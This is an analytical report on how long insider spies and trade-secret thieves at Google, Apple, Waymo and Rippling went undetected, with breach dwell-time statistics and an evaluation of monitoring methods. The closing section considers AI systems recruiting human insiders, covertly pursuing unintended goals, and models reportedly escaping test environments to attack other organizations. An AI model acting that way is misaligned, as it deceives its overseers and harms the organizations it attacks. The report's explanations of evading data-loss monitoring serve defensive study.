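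According to the *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Samaneh began sending Google files to a messaging app in August 2021 and sent more than 300 in all. Google had data-loss prevention software that logged transfers to such apps, but its security systems did not detect hers until about July 2023, nearly two years after she started. Those systems had caught Soroor copying files to a USB drive in 2022. She signed a statement that she had deleted everything, but prosecutors say she had also sent more than 35 files to the messaging app.

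A Google investigator interviewed Samaneh on about July 27, 2023. The company cut off her access in August and fired her in September, according to *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. On August 18 she signed a statement saying she had not shared the files with anyone.

Five days later, prosecutors say, someone began using her iPhone to photograph Khosravi's work screen, taking about 20 pictures in the first two days. Someone took about 24 more between about 10:30 and 11:15 p.m. on December 6, the night before the couple flew to Iran. During the trip, somebody opened about 19 of the photographs on Samaneh's laptop. The FBI searched the family's home in March 2024 and found a laptop holding more than 800 photographs of screens that showed Google or Company 2 material.

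In the indictment, prosecutors do not say that any company log revealed the photography. Company 2 monitored file transfers and the internet addresses from which employees logged in. Prosecutors allege that Khosravi opened or downloaded its confidential files while he was in Iran, where company policy prohibited any work. That could have left an unusually clear warning in the log, but the indictment does not show whether anyone at the company saw it. Company 2 fired him in August 2025, 17 months after the FBI's search. It may have known nothing until then, or it may have been cooperating with the investigation.

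Google's alert may have led the couple to switch from uploading files to photographing screens, but the evidence is inconclusive. Prosecutors describe the photographs as a way to avoid detection, and the timing fits. However, the photographs with published dates show Company 2's documents, and Samaneh had already lost her access to Google's. If the alert changed the couple's behavior, the effect appeared at a different company, which could not see Google's logs. Some of the undated photographs of Google material could also predate the alert.

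Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, and NDTV reported that all three had done so. They are free on bond, according to the latest public reports, and news of a trial is hard to find.

### How many spies carried secrets this way

Herbig's data on American spies indicate roughly how common memorizing is. Memory made up 5% of the recorded methods of carrying information for spies who began before 1980, 13% for those who began in the 1980s and 14% for those who began from 1990 to 2015. Electronic files rose from 3% to 11% to 28% across the same three groups.

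These percentages are shares of the recorded methods. The records have gaps because Herbig worked from public sources, which don't always show how a spy carried material. Memorizing is probably undercounted, because investigators can seize a drive or a stack of paper but may learn that a spy memorized material only if the spy confesses, as Montes did. If memorizing also helps spies avoid capture, some of those who did it most successfully will be missing from the data. The numbers are also small. If each spy had one recorded method, the rise from 5% to 14% would be from about three people to nine.

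The share for memorization barely changed after the 1980s, while the share for electronic files more than doubled. If monitoring had been pushing spies away from computers, the share for memorization should have grown most in the newest group. Up to 2015, spies seem to have taken advantage of computers more than they avoided them. The data end too soon after the federal monitoring standards to show how spies have responded to them.

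### What a spy gives up

Analog methods are slow. The table shows how long each method would take to copy 250,000 documents, about the number of diplomatic cables Chelsea Manning took. The figures are based on a 40-hour week for the manual methods and one photograph per document.

| Method | Pace | Time for 250,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, as Laatsch described it | 40 to 60 minutes each | 80 to 120 years |
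| Phone photographs, at the pace alleged for December 6 | 24 in 45 minutes | Nearly 4 years |
| Downloading, at Manning's slowest possible pace | 4,300 a day | 58 days |

How much Montes passed on from memory is harder to measure. She met her handlers in the Washington area from about January 1986 to late 1998, which would be roughly 220 to 330 meetings at one every two or three weeks. If she had recounted ten reports at each meeting, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be between 2,200 and 3,300, and Manning would have downloaded that many cables in less than a day.

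Monitoring that deters a spy from copying files can greatly reduce how much information is lost without helping the agency catch the spy sooner. It may even delay detection, because the spy no longer does the things most likely to trigger an alert. An agency protecting a database of cables could reasonably accept the risk of later detection in exchange for a smaller loss.

Limiting how much a thief can copy does not protect short secrets, such as an informant's name or the date of a planned operation, because anyone can memorize them. A processor's design is much harder to steal from memory, since hardly anyone could recite a long technical specification accurately. Photographing pages is far slower than downloading them, but it reproduces them exactly, and a thief who knows which pages matter may need only a few dozen.

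### Screen marks, phone bans and bag checks

Some defenders mark the screen with the user's name, either visibly across the document or hidden in changes too faint to notice, much as color printers encode a serial number in yellow dots. A photograph of the screen can then reveal whose account was open. But an investigator has to obtain the photograph first, so marks are much better suited to tracing a published leak than to discovering covert espionage. Public evidence of how often they have identified or deterred anyone is hard to find.

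The evidence on phone bans is also thin, and the known cases are discouraging. Thompson photographed her screen with a forbidden phone. The December 6 photographs in the California case were taken late at night and came from a spouse's phone, so they were probably taken at home, where an employer can't enforce a ban.

Bag checks have the best evidence, though it comes mostly from one spy's recollection. Montes left the documents in the building partly because of the checks, and this must have reduced what Cuba received. The checks did not expose her, and similar checkpoints did not stop Jonathan Toebbe from carrying out pages for years.

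Cameras can record actions that a computer cannot, as they did when Laatsch took notes. But analysts take notes all day, so a guard watching the video without a tip would have had little reason to stop him.

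## Waymo, Apple, Google and Rippling: how companies caught insiders

Companies, unlike intelligence agencies, have a reason to describe their monitoring in court. To win a trade secret case, they have to show that they took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so lawyers on both sides question witnesses about logs and alerts. In five of the six cases described here, something other than a log prompted the search, such as a resignation or an outside tip. Once the company looked, its logs usually settled the question within days. The insiders had gone undetected for between two days and 19 months.

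### Levandowski's download and the misdirected email

Anthony Levandowski was a manager on Google's self-driving car project, which became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo (2017) alleged in its complaint against Uber that he looked up how to reach its hardware design server on December 3, 2015. On December 11 he installed the software he needed and downloaded more than 14,000 files, including circuit board designs for LiDAR, the laser sensor the cars use to detect their surroundings. Three days later he attached a memory card to his laptop for about eight hours. On December 18 he wiped the laptop by reformatting it, and he hardly used it again.

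Levandowski resigned without notice on January 27, 2016. His new company, Otto, launched publicly in May, and Uber bought it in August for a reported $680 million.

On December 13, 2016, one of Waymo's suppliers copied a Waymo employee, apparently by accident, on an email titled "OTTO FILES." The attached drawing showed a circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. This email is the best-known part of the story. In its public statement about the lawsuit, Waymo (2017) describes the email before the download, which makes it sound as if the email exposed the theft.

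The complaint gives a different sequence of events. Waymo had grown worried about the resignations, Otto's quick launch and its sale to Uber, a rival, so it investigated the departures in the summer of 2016 and found Levandowski's download, six to nine months after he made it. The email arrived months later and suggested that Uber was using the designs. Waymo sued on February 23, 2017, ten weeks after the email and more than 14 months after the download.

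According to Courthouse News, Uber's lawyers argued at the 2018 trial that Waymo feared the competition and found the download while looking for damaging information. They showed the jury a July 2016 email in which Waymo's chief executive wrote that two more people were leaving for Otto and that he needed a plan. The two sides disagreed about Waymo's motives, but neither claimed that an alert had started the investigation.

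Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who designed the server, said that logging on downloaded the entire collection of files to the user's computer and that hardware engineers did this routinely, so Levandowski's download might not have looked suspicious. Zbrozek had told Waymo's lawyers in 2016 that it "didn't ring the alarm bells for me." Asked at trial whether anyone monitored such downloads, he said he knew of nobody who did. Uber wanted the jury to think that Waymo had protected its files badly, but Zbrozek made the remark about alarm bells months before the lawsuit, so it is fairly good evidence.

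An alert for bulk copying could have caught Chelsea Manning, but it would have been useless on a server where every engineer copied everything. Few engineers, however, would install the software for the first time, connect a memory card for eight hours and wipe the laptop, all within a week, as Levandowski did. He stayed at the company for another 40 days, so even a slow check of wiped laptops could have found him before he left.

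The forensic evidence was detailed once Waymo had it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say*, Waymo put the number of files at 14,107, and a forensic expert testified that Levandowski had copied them to external devices. PBS (2019) reported that Uber settled for $245 million and that the judge took the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation. Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts.

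Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count, which concerned a weekly project update, not the circuit board designs. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* quotes the judge calling it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen." President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had gone to prison, according to Malay Mail (2021).

### Two engineers on Apple's car project

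Apple caught Xiaolang Zhang much faster because it checked his records as soon as he resigned. Zhang designed circuit boards for Apple's secret self-driving car project. In *United States of America v. Xiaolang Zhang*, FBI agent Proudfoot (2018) described how the case unfolded over five days.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 28 | Zhang, on paternity leave, downloads files and visits the labs on a Saturday night |
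| April 29 | He downloads more files |
| April 30 | He resigns; Apple takes back his devices and cuts off his access |
| May 1 | Apple reviews his network activity, badge records and camera footage |
| May 2 | He admits taking files and hands over his wife's laptop |

Zhang first said that he was moving back to China to be near his sick mother. Later in the meeting, he said he would be working for XMotors, a Chinese electric car company. His supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in a member of security. If Zhang had mentioned only his mother's health, the supervisor might have been less suspicious, although Apple might have reviewed his records anyway.

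Apple's logs recorded 3,390 rows of activity by Zhang in one database on April 28 and 29, compared with 1,484 in the nine months from July 2017 through March 2018. His daily rate on those two days was about 300 times his usual rate. Anomaly detection software would almost certainly have caught such a jump, but Proudfoot mentions no alert, and Zhang's resignation led Apple to look.

Zhang denied being on campus during his leave until the interviewers told him they knew he had been there. The laptop held a folder of about 40 gigabytes, and Apple's forensic team judged roughly 60 percent of its data "highly problematic." Fortune (2018) reported that the FBI arrested him in July as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft*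 (2024).

The two-day undetected period is about as short as they get, but it applies only to the files. Zhang also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server from the labs before his leave began on April 1. For at least a month, nobody seems to have noticed they were gone. Apple learned about the missing server from Zhang himself, although it could count every database row he had opened.

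In January 2019, a colleague saw Jizhong Chen, another engineer on the project, taking photographs in Apple's secure workspace and reported him. According to the criminal complaint, Apple then found more than 2,000 project files on his personal computer, along with photographs from inside the building. The FBI arrested him shortly before a planned trip to China. Photographing a workspace leaves no log entry, so the colleague was probably Apple's best chance of noticing it. The colleague also reported it to people who acted, unlike the airmen who saw Jack Teixeira reading intelligence he did not need.

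### Ding's uploads and Google's closed case

Google had data-loss prevention software but took far longer to catch Linwei Ding, who worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into supercomputers. Most of the dates below come from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal Google account |
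| May 2, 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| November 24, 2023 | He pitches his own AI startup to investors in Beijing |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account |
| December 8, 2023 | A Google investigator interviews him about the December upload |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| About December 29, 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, searches his records and finds the earlier uploads |
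| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his flight to Beijing |

Google's software did detect the December upload, within six days. The Wire China reported from the trial that the upload contained 66 files, some with information about Google employees, and that Google worried Ding might be planning to leave and poach colleagues. Ding was in China looking for investors, and it was one in the morning there when he told the investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

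By then he had uploaded thousands of pages, and the log entries for them were up to a year and a half old. A search of his upload history on December 8 would have found the uploads three weeks earlier. Google had accepted a similar signed statement that August from one of the engineers in the screen-photograph case. Such a statement may help a company in court later, but it is a weak check because a thief can sign it falsely.

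Someone outside Google, whose identity isn't publicly known, then told the company about the Beijing pitch. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour later. The next morning he came to the office, where logs recorded him deleting thousands of files from his work laptop half an hour before Google locked it.

Ding had therefore gone undetected for about 18 and a half months when Google noticed the December upload, and for about 19 when it learned what he had really taken. Much as publication does for a leaker, his presentation put evidence of disloyalty where a stranger could see and report it. One of his slides advertised that his team had built Google's computing platform. Without the tip, Google might still have checked his records before his last day, January 5, but he would have had a good chance of catching his flight.

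### Why the software missed the uploads

Ding's method removed much of what Google's software looked for:

1. He opened a confidential page on Google's internal network.
2. He copied the text, or took a screenshot, and put it in the Apple Notes app on his work laptop.
3. He converted the notes to PDF files.
4. He uploaded the PDFs to his personal account.

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the copying stripped out details the software relied on to flag an upload, such as the authors' identifiers and the internal folder a document came from. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reported similar testimony from a Google security manager. The PDFs were new files that Ding had made, so they carried none of the originals' labels.

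Ding may have evaded Google's software partly by accident. He had taken notes in the same app since his first day at Google, on everything from chip designs to a self-help book, and his lawyers said he was only keeping a record of what he had learned. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone or opened them after the upload. The jury still found that he had stolen the files, but the method alone does not prove that he knew what Google's software checked.

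The volume of activity also made detection difficult. Google's systems logged about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding uploaded about 1,000 files over 346 days. If each file counted as one event, his uploads made up roughly one in two million of the events logged in that time. A rule that flagged one event in 10,000 would have given investigators about 600 alerts a day.

Google could have flagged large uploads to personal accounts, whatever the files contained. Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal account on the first day, so a daily limit of 100 would have caught him at once. It would also have flagged employees backing up their holiday photographs, and a thief who knew the limit could have spread the files over two days. Still, such a check seems worthwhile for people who work on a company's most valuable designs, because a theft would do more harm than the false alarms.

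A second safeguard failed. According to the indictment, Google compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and a mismatch would generate an alert. While Ding was in China in late 2023, he had his intern scan his badge in California, which should have produced a mismatch. The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag it. Investigators found the badge scan on security camera footage after the tip. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific."

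A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

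### How far back a departure review has to look

Apple's handling of Zhang is a good example of a departure review, in which a company examines what a resigning employee has recently opened and copied. The main advantage is having fewer people to check. About 2,700 Apple employees had access to the car project's databases. If a tenth of them left each year, the company would have about five reviews a week, which a small team could do properly. Those leaving would also have the most obvious use for the files, in a new job at a rival.

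Much depends on how far back the reviewer looks.

| Insider | Main copying | Resignation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | April 28 and 29, 2018 | April 30, 2018 | 1 to 2 |
| Levandowski | December 11, 2015 | January 27, 2016 | 47 |
| Ding | May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023 | December 26, 2023 | 238 to 584 |

A review looking back 30 days would have caught Zhang but missed Levandowski's main download. For Ding, it would have found only the December upload, for which Google had already accepted an excuse. A review looking back two years would have caught all three, and it would take little extra work if the company still had the logs, since software can search them.

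Waymo could have had the same result as Apple, because both companies had the records they needed. If Waymo had examined Levandowski's records on the day he resigned, it would have found the download before Otto launched or Uber bought the company. Instead it waited about half a year, until the departures had become a business problem. Detection took Apple two days and Waymo more than six months mostly because their procedures differed.

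A newer case suggests that routine checks can catch insiders even when nothing prompts a search. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files in July, shortly before he resigned, and says it discovered this the next month in a routine review of its security logs. He had already left by then, so it is hard to know whether the reviewers would have looked as closely at an employee who was staying.

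Departure reviews do not catch insiders who don't resign, such as someone paid by an outsider to stay in the job and keep sending material.

### Rippling's decoy

Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, sued its rival Deel in March 2025, alleging that Deel had paid an employee in Rippling's Dublin office to spy. Levandowski, Zhang and Ding were all pursuing their own plans when they took files. If Rippling is right, the Dublin employee had a handler who told him what to look for, which makes his case the closest corporate match to Korbein Schultz's.

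According to the complaint, the employee began searching Rippling's internal Slack messages for Deel's name in November 2024, averaging 23 searches a day. His job in payroll compliance gave him little reason to do so. A simple rule could have flagged these searches, as it could have flagged Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name, but Rippling describes no alert. It says it became suspicious after a reporter asked questions that drew on internal Slack messages. Staff could then check the logs to see who had been looking at such material.

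The logs gave Rippling a suspect, but they could not show who was receiving the information. To find out, it set a trap in early March:

1. Rippling created a Slack channel that nobody had any reason to use.
2. Its top lawyer sent a letter to a few people at the top of Deel and an outside lawyer, mentioning the channel and hinting that it contained material embarrassing to Deel.
3. Rippling watched the search logs.
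4. Within hours, the employee searched for the channel by name.

This kind of decoy avoids most of the false alarms that make ordinary monitoring so expensive. Thousands of employees might have an innocent reason to search for a competitor, but hardly anyone would search for an unused channel they had never heard of. Such a search is much stronger evidence than any number of odd searches, and its timing also connects the employee to the people who received the letter.

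Rippling needed a good idea of who the recipient was before it could send the letter, and an agency hunting an unknown spy for an unknown country does not have that. The test also relied on a careless handler, since one who waited two weeks, or asked a vague question instead of passing on the exact name, would have spoiled it. Decoys that sit on a network, such as a false file with a tempting title, do not need a known recipient, but curious employees may open them too.

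Rippling said the employee locked himself in a bathroom and then left the building when a court officer in Dublin served him with an order to hand over his phone. A few weeks later he gave a sworn statement that Deel had been paying him about €5,000 a month and that its chief executive had recruited him. Deel denied any legal wrongdoing, accused Rippling of trying to distract attention from Rippling's alleged sanctions violations, and brought its own claims. Both companies have a lot of money at stake, so neither account is neutral. The employee's statement supports Rippling's account, but he made it while cooperating with Rippling after it had caught him.

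If the allegations are true, the alleged spy at Rippling went undetected for about three months, less than a fifth as long as Ding. But he was also much easier to detect. He searched for the same word all day on a system that recorded every search, and someone used the results in a way that Rippling could see. A handler who had asked for two or three documents a month and kept them private might have had a source for years.

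### What prompted each search

| Insider | Trigger | Undetected period | What the logs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski, Waymo | Departures to a rival | 6 to 9 months | The download and the wiped laptop |
| Zhang, Apple | His resignation | 2 days for files, at least a month for hardware | The surge in database activity |
| Chen, Apple | A colleague's report | Unclear | Little about the photographs |
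| Ding, Google | An alert on a late upload, then an outside tip | About 19 months | The earlier uploads and his attempt to delete files |
| Rippling employee (alleged) | A reporter's questions | About 3 months | A suspect, then the response to the decoy |
| xAI engineer (alleged) | A routine log review | A few weeks | The discovery itself |

The companies were quick once they had a reason to look. Apple found Zhang's downloads in a day, and Google found a year of uploads within about a day of the tip. Company investigators usually start with a name, because a resignation or a colleague's report points to a particular person. In most of these cases, the company discovered the loss and identified the person responsible at the same time. The FBI, by contrast, took fourteen years to trace a known loss to Hanssen.

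The alert on Ding's December upload is the hardest entry to classify. Data-loss prevention software correctly flagged the upload and led a trained investigator to Ding, who allayed the investigator's suspicions in one video call. Counting the alert as the trigger would overstate how well Google's monitoring worked, but leaving it out would hide the software's success and the failed follow-up.

### Thefts that never reach a court

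Companies can sue only over thefts they have found, so these cases are little help in estimating how many they miss. Departing employees may also be overrepresented. Suppose that insiders commit 100 thefts, half of them by people about to resign, and that companies detect 80% of the thefts by leavers but only 10% of those by people who stay. The known cases would then consist of 40 thefts by leavers and 5 by stayers, so almost nine in ten would involve someone about to resign.

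Companies also choose which discoveries to make public. A lawsuit is expensive and reveals to customers that their supplier lost control of its files, so many firms presumably prefer a warning, a signed promise or a quiet dismissal. Firms that do sue have to persuade a judge that they guarded their secrets well, so the descriptions of monitoring in their complaints deserve some suspicion. The indictment of Ding lists cameras, badge checks, automated tools and human analysts, but he got past all of them for a year and a half.

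The public rarely sees cases like Google's first investigation of him, which nearly stayed private. As of December 8, 2023, he had uploaded some files, had not apologized, and had signed a form. If nobody had written to Google about a startup pitch in Beijing, the company's closed file might have been the only record of the case.

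## What intruder dwell times in breach reports show

Little is known about how long the typical corporate insider goes unnoticed, but there is a long public record for hackers who break in from outside. Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google, investigates breaches for clients and each year publishes their median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before being detected. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 days in 2025. Companies have become better at finding intruders, but the fall overstates the improvement, and the intruders who most resemble spies still go undetected for months.

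### How Mandiant counts the days

Mandiant counts only breaches it investigated. Its figures therefore leave out companies that handled a breach themselves and companies that never noticed an intruder, just as Herbig's data leave out uncaught spies. Since 2015, Mandiant has also reported separate medians for breaches that victims noticed themselves and breaches they heard about from someone else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reprints the whole series.

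| Year | All breaches (median days) | Victim noticed | Someone else told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | | |
| 2012 | 243 | | |
| 2013 | 229 | | |
| 2014 | 205 | | |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
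| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

Mandiant published an edition of its report in January 2011, before the one that gave the 416-day figure. Dark Reading's *An Advanced Persistent Threat Reality Check* (2011) said that most of the 120 victims in that edition had first been attacked two years before. The true starting point may therefore have been higher than 416 days.

In 2011, outsiders such as the police told 94% of victims about the breach, according to the edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* covering that year. By 2025, 52% of victims found the evidence themselves. This change probably lowered the overall median dwell time, because victims who notice a breach themselves have usually done so sooner.

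### Attackers who announce themselves

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them. They reveal the breach themselves when they make the demand, which shortens the median dwell time, much as publication shortens the median time to detect leaks. Mandiant's 2025 medians show this effect.

| How the victim learned of the breach | All breaches | Ransomware only |
|---|---|---|
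| The attacker announced it | 7 days | 5 days |
| The victim noticed | 9 days | 12 days |
| Another outsider told the victim | 25 days | 8 days |
| All | 14 days | 9 days |

The shortest dwell time in the table, five days, is for ransomware victims who learned of the intrusion only from the ransom demand. Those who detected it themselves took 12 days. A short dwell time can therefore mean that the attacker finished quickly.

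Ransom notes also make the right-hand column of the yearly series harder to interpret. In its long-run count of who noticed breaches first, Mandiant classifies a note from the attacker as outside notification. If it does the same for dwell times, some of the fall from 320 days in 2015 to 11 in 2024 came from criminals announcing their own attacks.

The median also depends heavily on whose cases go into it. *Adversaries Spend More Than 250 Hours Undetected in Target Networks on Average* (2021), from Sophos, another security company, reported a median of 11 days for 81 incidents, mostly from 2020, when Mandiant's figure was 24. Ransomware featured in 81% of the Sophos incidents but a quarter of Mandiant's, so the difference in medians does not show that Sophos's clients were twice as good at catching intruders.

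### How the median can fall on its own

Suppose a company like Mandiant investigates 100 breaches a year. Some are by quiet intruders, who go undetected for 0 to 200 days, spread evenly, with a median of 100. The rest are by ransomware attackers, who go undetected for 0 to 10 days, with a median of 5. If ransomware becomes more common, the median for all breaches falls, even though neither kind of intruder is found any faster.

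| | Quiet breaches | Ransomware breaches | Median for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90 | 10 | 89 days |
| Year 2 | 60 | 40 | 33 days |
| Year 3 | 40 | 60 | 8 days |

In the first year, all ten ransomware cases are over by day 10. The median is the day by which 40 of the 90 quiet intruders have also been found, which is 40/90 × 200, or day 89. In the second year, it is the day by which only 10 of the 60 quiet intruders have been found, which is day 33. By the third year, most cases are ransomware, and the median is about 8 days. A company with a quiet intruder still has an even chance of waiting more than 100 days to find it, as in the first year.

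The median dwell time in the Asia-Pacific region fell from 204 days to 54 in 2019, but FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020) warned that ransomware, at 18% of cases and with a dwell time of zero, had skewed the result. Without those cases the median was 94 days. The regional median had also risen from 172 days in 2016 to 498 in 2017, so a single year's change is weak evidence of a trend.

### How much of the improvement is real

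Ransomware's actual share of Mandiant's investigations rose less than in the example, from 14% in 2019 to 25% in 2020. The overall median dwell time fell from 56 days to 24 over the same period. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* quotes Mandiant calling the ransomware surge "a major factor" in the growing share of breaches found within 30 days, and gives enough detail to estimate the size of its effect.

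In 2020, 78% of ransomware breaches and 44% of other breaches had dwell times of 30 days or less. The share for all breaches was 52.5%, up from about 41% the year before. If ransomware had stayed at 14% of cases, the share would have been 0.14 × 78% + 0.86 × 44%, or 48.8%. The increase in ransomware therefore accounts for about a third of that year's improvement. The rest quite possibly came from better detection, though other kinds of crime may also have become quicker.

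Later figures also point to a real gain in detection speed. The median dwell time for breaches without ransomware fell from 45 days in 2020, according to SecurityWeek, to 36 in 2021, according to The Cyber Post. By 2025 ransomware was down to 13% of Mandiant's cases, and 59% of the other breaches were discovered within 30 days, compared with 44% in 2020. Excluding ransomware would probably raise the 2025 median of 14 days by only a few days. The share of intrusions lasting more than a year also fell, from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025.

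Increases in dwell time call for the same caution. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025 largely to long espionage cases and to North Koreans working in companies under false names. Victims who noticed a breach themselves took 9 days, one day less than in 2024, so there is little sign that their detection got worse.

Comparing 2011 with 2025 is harder because Mandiant's work has changed so much. In 2011 it concentrated on economic espionage and organized crime, and wrote mostly about attackers who wanted to stay hidden. The median dwell time for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, which is lower than the 2011 figure by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 30 for the headline figures. The smaller factor is rough because not all the 2011 cases were espionage, but it is probably the fairer guide to how detection of quiet intruders has changed.

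### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

Some state-backed intruders go undetected for far longer than 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions into American law firms, technology companies and their suppliers. The hackers, who were suspected of links to China, used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to keep their access and went undetected for 393 days on average.

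That figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with Mandiant's medians. If the durations followed the exponential pattern used earlier for American spies, a mean of 393 days would correspond to a median of about 272 days, still more than twice the figure for espionage as a whole.

The hackers went undetected for so long mainly because they installed BRICKSTORM on network appliances, such as the machines that run a company's virtual servers. These appliances often cannot run security software, and many companies leave them out of their central logs. The hackers then moved through the network with legitimate passwords. In at least two cases they copied an entire server that held login credentials. They never switched the copy on, so its security software never ran, and they could take the files they wanted from its disk.

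Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the hackers first got in, because the intrusion was older than the victim's logs. Mandiant notes that some organizations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. If such an organization discovers a 393-day intrusion, it has already lost the logs from the first ten months. Short retention would also help insiders. By the time Linwei Ding resigned from Google, 90 days of logs would have contained no record of his main uploads.

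### What carries over to insiders

An outside intruder has to take several steps that an employee does not, and each can give them away. They must break in, often by exploiting a software flaw or tricking someone over the phone, then find the valuable files and get access to them. Many also install malicious programs, which have to communicate with a machine outside the company. Yoder and colleagues advise companies to look for appliances that connect to unfamiliar internet addresses or log in to employees' desktops, because appliances rarely have reason to do either. An analyst who opens a report at their own desk with their own password produces no such signal.

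Much of the progress since 2011 could therefore have come from defenders getting better at spotting these steps, which would do little to catch insiders. Mandiant doesn't break down its figures in a way that would settle this, but the intruders who behaved most like employees seem to have gone undetected longest. In the 2011 investigations, when the median dwell time was 416 days, the attackers used valid credentials in every case, and only 54% of the affected machines had any malicious software on them. The BRICKSTORM hackers also relied on real passwords.

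Detecting an insider does not necessarily take at least 122 or 393 days. Colleagues may report an insider, as happened with Kevin Mallory and Apple's Jizhong Chen. Insiders also eventually resign, which can prompt a check, as it did when Xiaolang Zhang resigned from Apple. A hacker in another country faces neither risk. But an insider usually has only one victim, while a hacker who attacks many companies can be exposed by a mistake at any one of them, after which the police or a security firm can warn the rest.

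Fewer than 1% of the attacks in Mandiant's 2019 figures involved an insider, so the long fall in dwell time to 56 days almost entirely reflects attacks by outsiders. In 2025, 6% of the breaches whose origin Mandiant could identify began with insiders. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs and send their pay to the regime. Their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for espionage, and several of their intrusions lasted more than a year.

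These workers are the closest match in the data to a planted spy, though a loose one, because the employer itself gives them a password and a reason to log in. An employer can catch one by discovering that the name on the application is false, without ever noticing a stolen file. An identity check would not have caught someone like Korbein Schultz, who was who he claimed to be. Many of these workers also mainly want to keep drawing a salary, so they may take few risks with the company's data.

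Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for passwords or other access. This is closer to the ordinary recruitment of insiders, but Mandiant gives no separate dwell time for these cases. Some ended in attempted extortion, so the victim would have learned of the theft from the thieves.

### Surveys of insider incidents

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm that surveys companies about insider incidents, found in its 2025 study that companies took an average of 81 days to contain an incident, meaning to bring it under control. Containment can take weeks after a company discovers the problem, so this figure should not be compared with undetected periods such as Mandiant's 14 days or the 21 days before the NSA learned of Reality Winner's leak.

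The survey also includes incidents caused by careless employees, such as someone who emails a customer list to the wrong address, and by outsiders who have stolen an employee's password. Together these make up most of the total. If malicious insiders caused a quarter of the incidents, an average of 81 days to contain an incident could mean that theirs took 200 days and the rest about 41, or that theirs took 30 days and the rest 98.

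A security vendor paid for the study, and vendors that sell monitoring software benefit if insider incidents look common and slow to contain. The number may still be accurate, but like Mandiant's figures, it covers only incidents that someone noticed.

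## How long an insider recruited by an AI could expect to go undetected

An AI-recruited insider is a person with legitimate access whom an AI system has persuaded or paid to act for it. The person might be an engineer at an AI company, a government official or a technician at a supplier. There seems to be no public case of one, so any estimate has to be based on insiders who worked for human handlers or on their own. They went undetected for anything from a day to more than a decade, depending mostly on what they did. An AI handler would remove some of the triggers for detection, but the AI's own records could expose the insider in a new way.

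### Predictions, experiments and events

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an AI with strong social skills could recruit human supporters and persuade its keepers to release it. He did not estimate the probability of recruitment. Estimates for insider recruitment alone are hard to find, because forecasters usually ask about the wider risk of people losing control of AI.

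The likelihood also depends on whose purposes the AI serves. A foreign intelligence service could use one in place of a human recruiter, a fairly small step from Korbein Schultz's online handler. An AI acting on its own would need a goal its developer did not intend, and would have to hide what it was doing. There is some precedent for AI acting without permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations, although attacking an organization's computers doesn't require persuading anyone who works there.

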